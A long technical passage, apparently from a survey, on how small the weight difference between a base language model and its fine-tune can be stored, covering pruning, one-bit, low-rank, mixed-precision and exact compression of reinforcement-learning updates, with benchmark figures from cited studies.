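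Simple file formats need much more space than the theoretical minimum. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), which deals with the sparse updates that reinforcement learning produces without any pruning, starts from a format with four bytes for each position and two for each value. Positions then take up two thirds of the file, and a delta with 1% of its entries nonzero is only 33 times smaller than the model. Storing the gaps between nonzero entries takes less space, because the gaps are smaller numbers than the positions. Miahi and Belilovsky improved their compression by 23% by storing the gaps as smaller integers. Golomb coding, which gives short gaps shorter codes, comes close to the minimum.

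Deng and colleagues measured file sizes for BERT. The delta took up 417.7 MB uncompressed, at 32 bits per weight, and 11.4 MB after pruning at a drop rate of 99%. The surviving values account for only about 4.2 MB of that, so most of the file presumably records their positions.

DARE drops weight changes at random, without looking at the weights, so the file can store the random-number generator's starting value, or seed, instead of the positions of the changes it keeps. If 1% of the changes are kept as 4-bit values, the delta would take 0.04 bits per parameter, or 35 MB for 7 billion parameters. Magnitude pruning can't use a seed this way because its positions depend on the secret weights.

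The 80 MB and 35 MB figures are calculated sizes and don't show that a model rebuilt from such a file would work. The experiments that discarded 99% of the changes are discouraging for models of this size. The repaired versions of DARE lost between a third and two thirds of the full score on GSM8K. Keeping the largest 1% gave a score of zero for two of the three 7-billion-parameter models that Deng and colleagues tested, and 14.50 for the third.

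### Pruning combined with few-bit values

Storing the remaining changes in fewer bits shrinks the file further. In *GPT-Zip*, an early example presented at a 2023 workshop, Isik, Kumbong and colleagues pruned 95% of the delta and rounded the rest to 2-bit values. They tested four fine-tunes of OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on several Natural Instructions tasks and reported no loss of performance and sometimes a gain. If the positions of the remaining changes follow no pattern, storing them takes 0.29 bits per parameter and storing the values takes 0.10, which makes a 16-bit model about 41 times smaller. The paper reports "up to 52 times", probably because it counts differently, for example by comparing with 32-bit weights.

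*ComPEFT* (Yadav, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) keeps only the signs of the largest weight changes and sets all other changes to zero. It then gives every remaining change the same size, which is the standard deviation of the original weight changes times a factor α. Yadav and colleagues choose α by testing several values between 0.5 and 10 on a small validation set. When they instead used the average size of the remaining changes, models with 3 and 7 billion parameters did much worse.

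Yadav and colleagues calculate that keeping 5% of the changes takes 0.34 bits per parameter, 47 times less than 16 bits. In their tests on full fine-tunes, however, they also allowed higher shares, up to 50%, and the files were only 12 to 19 times smaller, at 0.84 to 1.33 bits per parameter. Those sizes correspond to keeping between about a sixth and a little over a third of the changes. The models were small ones from the BERT, RoBERTa and T5 families, and their average scores on seven language tasks changed by between −4.7 and +1.7 points. Most of the files were no smaller than a one-bit delta, so these results don't show that signs alone are enough at 5%.

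The method also works on LoRA adapters, though its results there probably look better than they are. Yadav and colleagues compressed eight adapters for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA by an average factor of 26, to 58 MB each. The average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 59.29 to 63.45. But seven of the eight compressed versions scored between 62.95 and 63.43, although the originals had ranged from 55.34 to 60.67. The simplest explanation is that compression removed most of the adapters' effect on this test and left something close to the base model. There is better evidence that the learned ability survived in a 3-billion-parameter model, where adapters were trained for the tasks they were tested on and the average score stayed at 89.5 with files 13 times smaller.

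DeltaDQ, the method of Jiang and colleagues, starts by dropping weight changes at random, but spreads the drops more evenly by dividing each row of a matrix into groups and dropping the same share of each. It then rescales the remaining changes. It chooses the group size by comparing attention scores in the model's first layer before and after dropping. With one change in eight kept, WizardMath-7B scored 52.69 on GSM8K using DeltaDQ and 50.11 using DARE.

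DeltaDQ then rounds the remaining changes to evenly spaced values between the smallest and the largest change. Using sixteen values, or 4 bits, did not reduce accuracy. Using four lowered the score to 33.43, and using two lowered it to zero, probably because the only values left were the two extremes, which are far too large for most changes. DeltaDQ also splits the values into groups, which moves information from the values into the positions. The version that Jiang and colleagues call "128×" takes 0.54 bits per parameter for positions and 0.5 for values, a total of 1.04 bits, so it is about as large as a one-bit delta. Their "512×" version of WizardMath-70B keeps one change in 32 and takes about 0.33 bits per parameter, or 2.8 GB. It scored 79.90, which is 1.9 points below the original.

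*Breaking the Compression Ceiling* reports compressing a 7-billion-parameter model's delta 80×. That delta takes about 0.49 bits per parameter when the positions of the remaining weight changes are included. The same method pruned 97% of a 13-billion-parameter model's delta, which brings it to about 0.31 bits per parameter. Both compressed models scored slightly higher on average than the original fine-tunes (45.57 against 45.37 for the smaller model and 52.05 against 50.94 for the larger).

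DeltaDQ's files could be smaller if they stored a random seed instead of the positions of the kept changes. The rebuilt weights would be identical, so the measured scores would still apply. WizardMath-7B would take 0.5 bits per parameter, or about 440 MB, while losing 2.8 points on GSM8K. WizardMath-70B would take 0.125 bits per parameter, or about 1.1 GB. Plain DARE reaches the same size on the larger model by keeping one change in 128 at 16 bits, and it scores 79.07, nearly as high as DeltaDQ.

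## Low-rank and mixed-precision deltas

One-bit deltas and pruning treat a weight matrix as a list of separate numbers, whereas low-rank approximation uses regularities across whole rows and columns.

### A matrix as a sum of patterns

In the simplest kind of matrix, every row is a multiple of the same row. A file can store such a matrix as one column of numbers and one row of numbers, because each entry is the product of a number from the column and a number from the row. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard procedure that writes any matrix as a sum of these simple patterns:

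Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u is a column and each vᵀ is a row, both scaled to length 1, so the number σ in front (the singular value) gives the strength of the pattern. The patterns are ordered from strongest to weakest. The rank of a matrix is the number of patterns with nonzero strength, which is at most the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. Keeping only the first r patterns gives the closest possible matrix of rank r, and the squared error is the sum of the squared strengths of the patterns left out.

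The small matrix of weight changes used earlier to explain one-bit deltas has rows +2, −1, +6 and −3, +1, −5. Its two patterns have strengths of 8.67 and 0.94. The second row is roughly the first with the signs reversed, so the stronger pattern alone approximates the rows well, as +2.6, −1.0, +5.7 and −2.4, +1.0, −5.3. The squared error is 0.88, compared with 22 when only the signs and a single scale are stored. But this saves almost no space, since the pattern takes five numbers and the matrix has only six.

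The saving comes with large matrices. For an n × m matrix, r patterns take r(n + m) numbers, with the strengths multiplied into the columns. At 16 bits per number, that is

bits per parameter = 16r(n + m) / (nm)

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this comes to r/128 bits per parameter. Rank 16 takes 0.125 bits, the same as a rank-16 adapter. Rank 128 takes 1,048,576 numbers, or one bit per parameter. At rank 2,048, the patterns take as much space as the matrix itself.

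### How many patterns a fine-tune needs

A one-bit delta keeps about 64% of the squared size of normally distributed changes, whether or not they have any structure. How much a low-rank delta keeps depends on that structure. If the changes were pure noise, the strongest 128 of 4,096 singular components would hold only about 11%.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 2-7B Chat. Each pair of scores in the table shows the score before distillation, then the score after. The low-rank sizes are slightly below r/128 because some of the model's matrices are not square.

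| Version | Bits per compressed weight | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 38.96 | 13.57 |
| Rank 16 | 0.1 | 42.57 / 42.42 | 7.13 / 5.05 |
| Rank 128 | 0.8 | 43.90 / 43.32 | 17.82 / 11.83 |
| One-bit delta | 1 | 41.10 / 44.95 | 18.27 / 20.24 |
| Fine-tune | 16 | 45.32 | 22.74 |

With a rank-16 delta, the model was worse at arithmetic than the base model alone. Liu and colleagues conclude that deltas from full fine-tuning have fairly high rank, and their plot of one matrix from Vicuna-7B is consistent with this. The case against rank 128 is weaker than it looks. Before distillation, the rank-128 delta roughly matched the one-bit delta on GSM8K and beat it on TruthfulQA, but did worse in conversation (5.68 against 6.31 on MT-Bench). Distillation then raised the one-bit delta's scores and lowered the rank-128 delta's scores on both tests in the table.

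Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained all the weights of Llama 2-7B on programming and mathematics and applied SVD to the changes. Noise gives almost any matrix full rank in the strict sense, so the useful measure is the number of patterns that account for most of its squared size. That number was 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter, and it grew during training.

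Reinforcement learning seems to be an exception. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took models trained with RL on all their weights and kept only the strongest rank-1 component of each matrix's change, scaled up to the size of the full change. On average, the rebuilt models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests. Models trained on example answers or on another model's outputs needed many more components, and their weight changes were 10 to 100 times larger. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) restates the finding and adds that keeping more components makes little difference. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) reports that the strongest component's share of the change grows during early training.

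Storing one pattern per matrix takes about 0.008 bits per parameter, or 7 MB for a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the 99% figure is a ratio of scores, so actual retention may well be lower.

### Why a low-rank adapter can still work

An adapter can work with 16 or 64 patterns even when a full fine-tune needs hundreds, because the adapter's rank is limited during training, while a full fine-tune's is limited only when its weight changes are compressed afterward.

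SVD takes a finished change and keeps its strongest patterns. Those patterns matter most for the squared error in the weights, which is a poor guide to how the model behaves. Training also tuned all the patterns together, and nothing adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the loss of the others. With LoRA, the limit applies from the first training step, so training fits the few available patterns to do the whole job. Many different weight changes can produce similar behaviour, and training needs to find only one of them that has low rank. (Some adapters go further and use fewer numbers than a single pattern per matrix.)

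*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that low-rank and full fine-tuning change the weights in structurally different ways even when they reach the same accuracy.

The rank needed depends on the task. When Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B on 395,000 mathematics questions with answers, full fine-tuning reached 64.2 on GSM8K and a rank-64 adapter reached 62.4. On programming exercises, full fine-tuning reached 49.7 on HumanEval, while adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 reached about 36, 42 and 50. A rank-256 adapter takes two bits per parameter of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, twice as much as a one-bit delta. In continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens, rank 256 scored below full fine-tuning, with 22.4 against 26.3 on HumanEval and 20.3 against 29.3 on GSM8K.

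### More bits for the stronger patterns

Storing each number in a low-rank delta with fewer than 16 bits leaves room for more patterns in a file of the same size. *Delta-CoMe*, by Ping, Wang and colleagues, tested this on WizardMath-7B, always at a nominal size of one bit per parameter. The middle column is calculated for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

| Bits per number | Patterns kept | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
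| 16 | 128 | 43.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 47.8 |
| 4 | 512 | 51.6 |
| 3 | 682 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 50.6 |
| 8, 3 and 2 | 1,002 | 53.6 |

The last row shows the final method, mixed precision. The two strongest patterns get 8 bits per number, the next 32 get 3 bits, and the rest get 2 bits until the space runs out. Compared with using 2 bits for everything, this drops 22 of the weakest patterns but scores three points higher. Precision matters more for strong patterns because a pattern's strength multiplies its rounding errors.

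The rounding uses GPTQ, an established method that runs sample text through the model and chooses rounded values that change each layer's outputs as little as possible.

The next table compares the result with a plain low-rank delta and a one-bit delta of the same nominal size. MBPP is another set of short programming tasks, and Magicoder and WizardCoder are programming fine-tunes of Code Llama. The retention figures are calculated from the scores.

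| Fine-tune and test | Base | Fine-tune | Low-rank | One-bit | Mixed precision | Retention, one-bit | Retention, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-7B, GSM8K | 11.0 | 55.2 | 43.2 | 45.6 | 53.6 | 78% | 96% |
| WizardMath-7B, MATH | 2.9 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 71% | 93% |
| Magicoder-7B, HumanEval | 38.4 | 70.7 | 56.7 | 57.3 | 67.1 | 59% | 89% |
| Magicoder-7B, MBPP | 47.6 | 69.2 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 67.9 | 85% | 94% |
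| WizardMath-13B, GSM8K | 17.8 | 63.9 | 54.2 | 54.8 | 58.9 | 80% | 89% |
| WizardCoder-13B, HumanEval | 43.3 | 60.4 | 53.0 | 51.8 | 57.9 | 50% | 85% |

Ping and colleagues chose the bit widths by their GSM8K scores, which slightly inflates the method's result on that test but not on the programming tests. Shi and colleagues, a separate team, got similar results on newer models, including fine-tunes of Llama 3.1-8B. On MATH, the base model scored 51.9 and the fine-tuned model 67.8. The compressed versions scored 61.0 with a low-rank delta, 63.2 with a one-bit delta and 67.2 with a mixed-precision delta, which kept 96% of the gain from fine-tuning.

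The real size is somewhat above one bit per parameter. The size formula in *Delta-CoMe* leaves out the scales GPTQ stores, one for every 128 numbers, which add about 0.06 bits per parameter if each takes 16 bits. Each additional 7-billion-parameter delta took about 1.3 GB of GPU memory, or roughly 1.6 bits per parameter. A one-bit delta takes about the same amount of memory, presumably because the embedding table and output layer stay uncompressed in both.

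### Fewer than one bit per parameter

Mixed precision also combines well with pruning. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ImPart*, apply random dropping to the columns and rows of the patterns instead of to the delta itself. They first delete the weakest 60% to 80% of the patterns. In each remaining pattern k, they drop a share of the numbers that depends on its strength:

share dropped = γ · (1 − (σₖ/σ₁)^C)

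The strongest pattern keeps all its numbers. C is 1 or 0.5, and γ sets the total size. Like DARE, the method enlarges the surviving numbers to compensate for the dropped ones. At 1/32 of the delta's original size, dropping the same share from every pattern instead reduced WizardMath-13B's GSM8K score from 60.20 to zero.

They then round the remaining numbers as *Delta-CoMe* does. The table gives scores, with retention in brackets, for three 13-billion-parameter models: WizardMath on GSM8K, WizardCoder on HumanEval, and Llama 2 Chat on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions.

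| Bits per parameter | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.22 (101%) | 62.20 (109%) | 32.16 (90%) |
| 0.5 | 64.29 (101%) | 58.54 (96%) | 30.87 (81%) |
| 0.25 | 62.32 (96%) | 57.32 (91%) | 30.68 (80%) |
| 0.125 | 60.35 (92%) | 56.71 (89%) | 27.73 (60%) |

At an eighth of a bit per parameter, the delta of a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 200 MB. This assumes the file stores a random seed instead of the positions of the kept weights, which is possible because the drop rates follow from the strengths. Much of the result comes from simply combining pruning with rounding, since ordinary random dropping followed by rounding scored 58.00 on GSM8K at the same size, only 2.35 points lower. The chat model lost more than the other two, which fits the earlier finding that general assistants tolerate less pruning than mathematics models.

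A newer method works out the bit widths instead of fixing them in advance. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled SVD-based Delta Compression via Quantization Error Minimization*, show that the error from rounding the row of pattern i is

error = σᵢ² × (squared change in the row's output on sample text)

The software measures the second factor at several bit widths for every pattern, then finds the combination of widths with the smallest total error within the size limit. It can also assign a pattern zero bits. The process takes about an hour on one GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model. The method can target any size, whereas *Delta-CoMe* gives a recipe for only one.

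The improvement is clearest on difficult tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 80.2 on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, and its base scored 70.6. At one bit per parameter, the *Delta-CoMe* recipe scored 74.8 and the newer method 77.7, so the share of the fine-tuning gain retained rose from 44% to 74%. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the AIME score rose from 30.0 to 36.7, a difference of two problems averaged over three runs. The uncompressed model scored 40.0.

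Neither method is always better. On MATH-500, a 14-billion-parameter model trained in the same way scored 82.8 with a one-bit delta, 80.2 with the newer method and 76.5 with the *Delta-CoMe* recipe. Li and colleagues combine the two approaches by storing the signs first and then adding a low-rank correction.

### Compressed fine-tunes against adapters of the same size

Training an adapter also produces a small delta, but Ping and colleagues got better results by fully fine-tuning a model on the same data and compressing the delta to the same size. Averaged over two mathematics and two programming tests, the base model scored 10.5, the rank-128 LoRA adapter 29.8, and the compressed full fine-tune 41.9. The adapter was probably badly set up. Its scale factor α was 16, but the usual advice is twice the rank, which would be 256. Biderman and colleagues follow that advice and found LoRA very sensitive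 to such settings.

Xiong and colleagues repeated the comparison with α at 256, on a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek and 50,000 training examples for each subject. The gap shrank but didn't close:

| Version | Bits per parameter | Average score | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 22.2 | 0% |
| Rank-128 adapter | 1 | 35.5 | 67% |
| Rank-128 adapter, compressed | 0.25 | 35.2 | 66% |
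| Full fine-tune, compressed | 1 | 40.8 | 94% |
| Full fine-tune, compressed | 0.25 | 38.4 | 82% |
| Full fine-tune | 16 | 42.0 | 100% |

The adapter lost almost nothing when compressed to a quarter of its size, so it needed far fewer than 16 bits per number. Compressed to a quarter of a bit per parameter (about 220 MB for a model of this size), the full fine-tune still kept more of its gain than the adapter did at four times the size.

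## Exact compression of reinforcement-learning updates

Exact copies of a fine-tuned model usually take much more space than approximate ones. Srinivasan Ashok losslessly compressed a GPT-2 delta, but only to 66% of its original size. In the one exception, Miahi and Belilovsky losslessly compressed the change from a single step of reinforcement learning about a hundredfold. The two results differ in number format, kind of training, and how much training separates the models being compared.

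### Why the GPT-2 delta stays large

The 147 GPT-2 tensors take 343 MB at 32 bits per weight. Srinivasan Ashok's method, ULPack, compressed them to 227 MB. FM-Delta, a similar method that Ning and colleagues published in 2024, compressed them to 234 MB, or 68% of the original size.

Both methods order all the values the format can represent, from most negative to most positive, and count how many places apart the base and fine-tuned weights are. This works better than comparing binary digits, because neighbouring values can differ in many digits. In one 16-bit format, 1 and the next value below it differ in eleven digits.

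The file stores the length of each difference as a short code and most of the remaining digits in full. ULPack also predicts the length from the base weight, which the receiver already has. A change of a given size spans many more representable values when the weight is close to zero, so small weights tend to have long differences. Between late checkpoints of BLOOM, stored in BF16, this prediction made the files 11% smaller. For a series of 32-bit BERT checkpoints, it made them only 1.6% smaller, because random-looking final digits made up 82% of the file, compared with 24% for BLOOM.

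Much of GPT-2's poor result therefore probably comes from its 32-bit format. A 32-bit weight has 16 more bits than a BF16 weight, and fine-tuning affects nearly all of them. Srinivasan Ashok tested only this fine-tune, which was not trained with RL.

### Why an RL step leaves most weights unchanged

RL changes few weights in BF16 because most updates are too small to alter the stored values, not because few weights receive a gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the gradients were nonzero at every step.

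Their size depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Nearly all language models use some version of Adam, which, leaving out a tiny constant, changes each weight by

step = η · m / √v

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. If the gradient stays at g, m is g and √v is the absolute value of g, so the weight moves by exactly η whatever the size of g. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m shrinks and the weight moves less. A sudden jump in the gradients can make the step larger than η, but never larger than 10η with Adam's usual settings, or about 1.4η with the settings many large models use.

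The learning rate thus sets the scale of every change, and in RL it has to be low. Miahi and Belilovsky mostly used 3 × 10⁻⁶, and their training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Supervised fine-tuning is typically stable at higher rates.

Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are 2⁻¹³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, apart, because BF16 has 128 evenly spaced values between 1/64 and 1/32 (about 0.0156 and 0.0313). Every number rounds to the nearest of these values, and the numbers that round to the same value form a rounding cell. The middle of a cell is about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ from its edge, so a weight that starts there and moves 3 × 10⁻⁶ per step needs roughly 20 steps in the same direction before its BF16 value changes.

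Smaller weights change more easily because their cells are narrower. A single step of η = 3 × 10⁻⁶ can typically move a weight out of its cell only if the weight is below about 256η, or 0.00077. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, 94.8% to 97.6% of the weights were larger than that.

### How many weights change in one step

The five models had between half a billion and 7 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Miahi and Belilovsky trained each on MATH problems for 400 steps, with four random seeds, and compared the BF16 weights bit by bit after every step. Every step left more than 98% of the weights unchanged, and the average was about 99%.

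The appendix describes these runs as pure BF16 training, in which any change too small to alter a BF16 weight is lost. Most training software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, which could have let small changes accumulate until they altered many more BF16 weights. A separate run on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which kept such a copy, is therefore the more important test. In that run, more than 99.4% of the BF16 weights stayed the same at each step.

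Fewer weights change than the learning rate alone would predict. With a 32-bit copy, weights are scattered throughout their cells, so some are always close to an edge. If every weight near 0.02 moved by the full 3 × 10⁻⁶, one in 40 (2.5%) would cross an edge at each step. The median weight in this model is about 0.018, yet fewer than 0.6% changed. Typical steps must therefore be well below the learning rate, presumably because gradients that keep changing sign partly cancel out in Adam's average.

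### From unchanged weights to small files

Exact updates matter in RL because one group of machines trains the model while another generates the answers used for training, and the second group constantly needs the latest weights. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a run spread over several locations in which sending the 62 GB of weights for a 32-billion-parameter model took an average of 14 minutes per round.

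Their software, PULSE, sends a patch that lists the positions of the changed weights and their new BF16 values. The receiver overwrites only those weights. Because it copies values instead of adding differences, rounding errors don't build up across patches. Each patch includes a checksum of the complete updated model, and every reconstruction in the experiments matched its checksum.

In the paper's main example, the update to a 14 GB model with 7 billion parameters compresses to a 140 MB patch, or 0.16 bits per parameter. In measurements at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, patches were on average 79 times smaller than the model, which would be 177 MB for a 14 GB model. In a live run over the public internet at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, uploads averaged 108 MB, or about 130 times smaller than the model, even though each could cover up to eight training steps. The models in that run improved by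 about 50 percentage points on mathematics and programming problems, so the small patches didn't mean that the models were learning little.

PULSE's patches could be smaller still, because they contain each new value in full even though the receiver already has the old one. If nearly all the changed weights moved to a neighbouring BF16 value, one bit per changed weight would be enough to record the direction. With 1% of the weights changed, positions and directions together would take about 80 MB for a model of this size.

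Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure for a much larger model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its coding model Composer 2 on a public base with 1.04 trillion parameters. After every RL training step, Cursor updated the weights on clusters in the United States and Europe by sending only the difference from the previous upload. For the whole model, this difference compressed to "a handful of gigabytes".

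This is Cursor's own measurement, and it is imprecise. If "a handful" means 5 GB, the update took 0.04 bits per parameter and was about 400 times smaller than the model would be in BF16. That ratio may overstate the compression, since Cursor doesn't state the format of the weights it sent. Most of the model's parameters probably ran in a 4-bit format, and the update would be only about 100 times smaller than a 4-bit copy.

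A coarser format also rounds weights to more widely spaced values, so fewer weights change. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate, but did not measure, that about 99.7% of weights would stay the same at each step in an 8-bit format and 99.85% in a 4-bit one. For a trillion parameters, the positions and directions of the remaining changes would take roughly 2 to 4 GB, which fits Cursor's figure well.

### Why the steps don't add up to the delta

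These sizes don't measure how far a model has moved from its base. Over 400 steps, patches of 140 MB add up to 56 GB, four times the size of the 14 GB model. Beyond 100 steps, sending the whole model again would take less space than sending all the patches.

The sum grows so large because the patches keep recording changes to the same weights. If each step changed a different 1%, 32 steps would change 32% of the weights. When Miahi and Belilovsky compared models 32 steps apart, fewer than 3% of the weights differed. Small weights can change at almost every step, and a weight near the edge of its cell can flip back and forth.

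A longer run shows the same pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined 21 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model during RL. About 7% of the weights changed between consecutive checkpoints, which adds up to 140% over 20 intervals, but only about 23% differed between the start and the end.

So the size of a whole-run delta has to come from comparing the final model directly with the one that training started from.

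### How many weights change over a whole run

Mukherjee and colleagues made this comparison for models trained with seven RL methods, including some that learn from stored judgments of answers. They report that RL changed only 5% to 30% of the weights, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model, differed from its base in only 14% of its weights even after more than 8,000 steps of RL.

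These figures depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. For weights below about 0.002, neighbouring BF16 values are closer together than that, so a small weight could move to a new value and still count as unchanged. A lossless file has to record such a move. The appendix also gives results for a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which is close to an exact comparison:

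| Model after RL | Weights changed, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Weights changed, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | 5% | 12% |
| Eurus 7B | 4% | 28% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 31% | 32% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 19% | 48% |

The tolerance hardly affects the count of changed weights for DeepSeekMath, but it excludes six sevenths of them for Eurus. Under the stricter test, the share of changed weights ranges from 12% to 50% across the twelve models in the appendix.

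Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, call a fixed tolerance unreliable for this reason. Using a test equivalent to comparing every bit, they found that RL had changed between 8% and 64% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning had changed 81% to more than 99%. The 64% figure is for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from a long run that combined mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles.

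Longer training generally changes more weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of unchanged weights falls as RL continues, while accuracy fluctuates. In the run with 21 checkpoints, the share of unchanged weights seemed to level off at around 80%. Mukherjee and colleagues take this, together with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, as evidence that most weights would remain unchanged however long training lasts. The 64% figure makes that doubtful, at least for small models with varied training data.

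### Is the sparsity real?

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity to the learning itself. They argue that a model trained on answers close to what it would write anyway has little to change. When they trained a model on its own correct answers with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, about 91% of the weights stayed the same. In a preference-trained model that had learned from other models' answers, only about 8% did. These comparisons are persuasive, though some use public models whose learning rates may also have differed.

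They also repeated two RL runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models matched or beat the originals on nearly every test, and no weight differed from its counterpart by more than 10⁻⁴. So the model can learn the task without changing the other weights.

However, the weights that appear unchanged may have received updates too small for BF16 to represent. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated the same training with 32-bit numbers instead of BF16. The resulting models performed identically, but their updates were no longer sparse. This suggests that RL does update most of the weights, which agrees with the dense gradients that Miahi and Belilovsky measured.

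When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, as the rounding explanation predicts. But they argue that rounding can't be the only cause, because their training software accumulates gradients and keeps the optimizer's averages in 32 bits. In their account, the base model's structure steers RL towards certain weights, and BF16 then hides the smaller changes elsewhere.

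The evidence for steering is good. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from the same starting point, with different data and methods. When two models were compared, 55% to 60% of the positions in one layer that had changed in either model had changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed visible stripes along rows and columns. When the team rearranged a layer's weights without changing the model's behaviour, the overlap with an ordinary training run fell to chance in that layer but stayed high in the others.

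Such overlap means that a public RL fine-tune of the same base provides some information about which weights changed in a secret one. With the figures above, knowing one model's changed positions would reduce the space needed to record another's by only about 8%.

A working copy needs the weights only in the format in which the company runs the model. If that format is BF16, the unchanged weights take almost no space to store, whether RL left them unchanged or rounding hid the changes. Knowing the cause of the sparsity does help to predict that the saving will disappear at higher learning rates, in longer runs, and in formats with more digits.

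### How large an exact whole-run delta would be

None of these studies reports the file size of a complete RL delta, but it can be estimated from the share of weights that changed. The next table does this for a model with 7 billion parameters, using the shares that Zhu and colleagues measured for four models. Each size includes the positions of the changed weights, assuming that the positions follow no pattern. The columns differ in the number of bits used to store each changed value.

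| Weights changed | Model with this share | 1 bit per change | 3 bits per change | 16 bits per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | UloRL-A3B (30 billion parameters) | 434 MB | 579 MB | 1.5 GB |
| 20% | RL run on Qwen3-8B-Base | 807 MB | 1.2 GB | 3.4 GB |
| 46% | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1.3 GB | 2.1 GB | 7.3 GB |
| 64% | ProRL v2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 1.4 GB | 2.5 GB | 9.8 GB |

A PULSE patch uses sixteen bits per changed weight before general-purpose compression. One bit is enough only if every changed weight moved to a neighbouring BF16 value. When 20% of the weights have changed, the number of bits needed is probably close to one. The average weight has then moved, before rounding, by roughly a fifth of the gap between neighbouring values, so few should have moved two or more places. The exceptions are mostly very small weights, whose values lie close together. With one to three bits per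 change, the exact delta takes 0.9 to 1.3 bits per parameter, or 0.8 to 1.2 GB, which is 12 to 17 times smaller than the 14 GB model.

An exact copy of such a fine-tune therefore takes about as much space as a one-bit delta. The estimate is less certain at 64%, since more weights will have moved several places, but even 2.5 GB is less than a fifth of the full model's size.

The embedding table and output layer may also take up less space in an exactly compressed RL update than in a one-bit delta. *Sparsity Curse* found that supervised fine-tuning changed the output layer considerably but RL did not.

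Lossy methods can produce much smaller files. Cai and colleagues needed only a single pattern per matrix, or about 7 MB for a model of this size. This can be reconciled with the finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that the changes from RL have more than 99% of the highest possible rank, because noise alone can give a matrix full rank. Rounding adds such noise by turning a smooth change across a matrix into isolated jumps. An exact file has to store every jump, including those that don't affect the model's behaviour.

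The estimate also assumes that RL started directly from the public base, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the Qwen3-8B run in the table. Many developers fine-tune on example answers first. In one 8-billion-parameter model that Zhu and colleagues examined, this supervised fine-tuning changed 99.4% of the base's weights, and RL then changed 30.5% of the resulting weights. If the intermediate model is secret, an outsider has to compute the delta from the public base, so nearly every weight in it will be nonzero. Similarly, Cursor trained Composer 2 further on a large collection of code before RL began, and the updates of a few gigabytes don't include the changes from that stage.

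## Fine-tunes trained to fit in a few bytes

A LoRA adapter is small because the developer limits its size before training starts. Taking this approach to the extreme produces by far the smallest files, some under 100 bytes.

### From millions of trained numbers to one

The idea that fine-tuning needs few adjustable numbers comes from research on intrinsic dimension, which Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied to language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). Instead of training every weight, the developer picks k random directions, each of them a fixed change to all the weights at once. Training then decides only how far to move along each one:

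Δ = θ₁D₁ + θ₂D₂ + … + θₖDₖ

A random seed regenerates the directions D, so the file only has to store the k numbers θ. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest k at which the model still does nearly as well as after full training. For fine-tuning, it is tiny compared with the number of weights.

Ordinary LoRA can't go below rank 1, which still trains about 3 million numbers, or 6 MB, for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) tested nothing smaller than rank 1, but found that rank 1 can be enough to match full fine-tuning with RL. This fits the earlier finding that a single pattern per matrix preserves most of an RL delta's effect.

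LoRA-XS, which Bałazy and colleagues published in 2024, gets below that size by reusing patterns from the base model. It applies SVD to the base matrix W itself, keeps the r strongest patterns, and trains only how to recombine them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

U contains the columns of these patterns, Vᵀ their rows and Σ their strengths. Anyone can compute all three from the public base. R is an r × r table of trained numbers. Its entry in row a and column b makes the layer respond to input pattern b with more of output pattern a. With r = 1, R is a single number, so Qwen2.5-7B needs 196 numbers, one for each large matrix in its layers.

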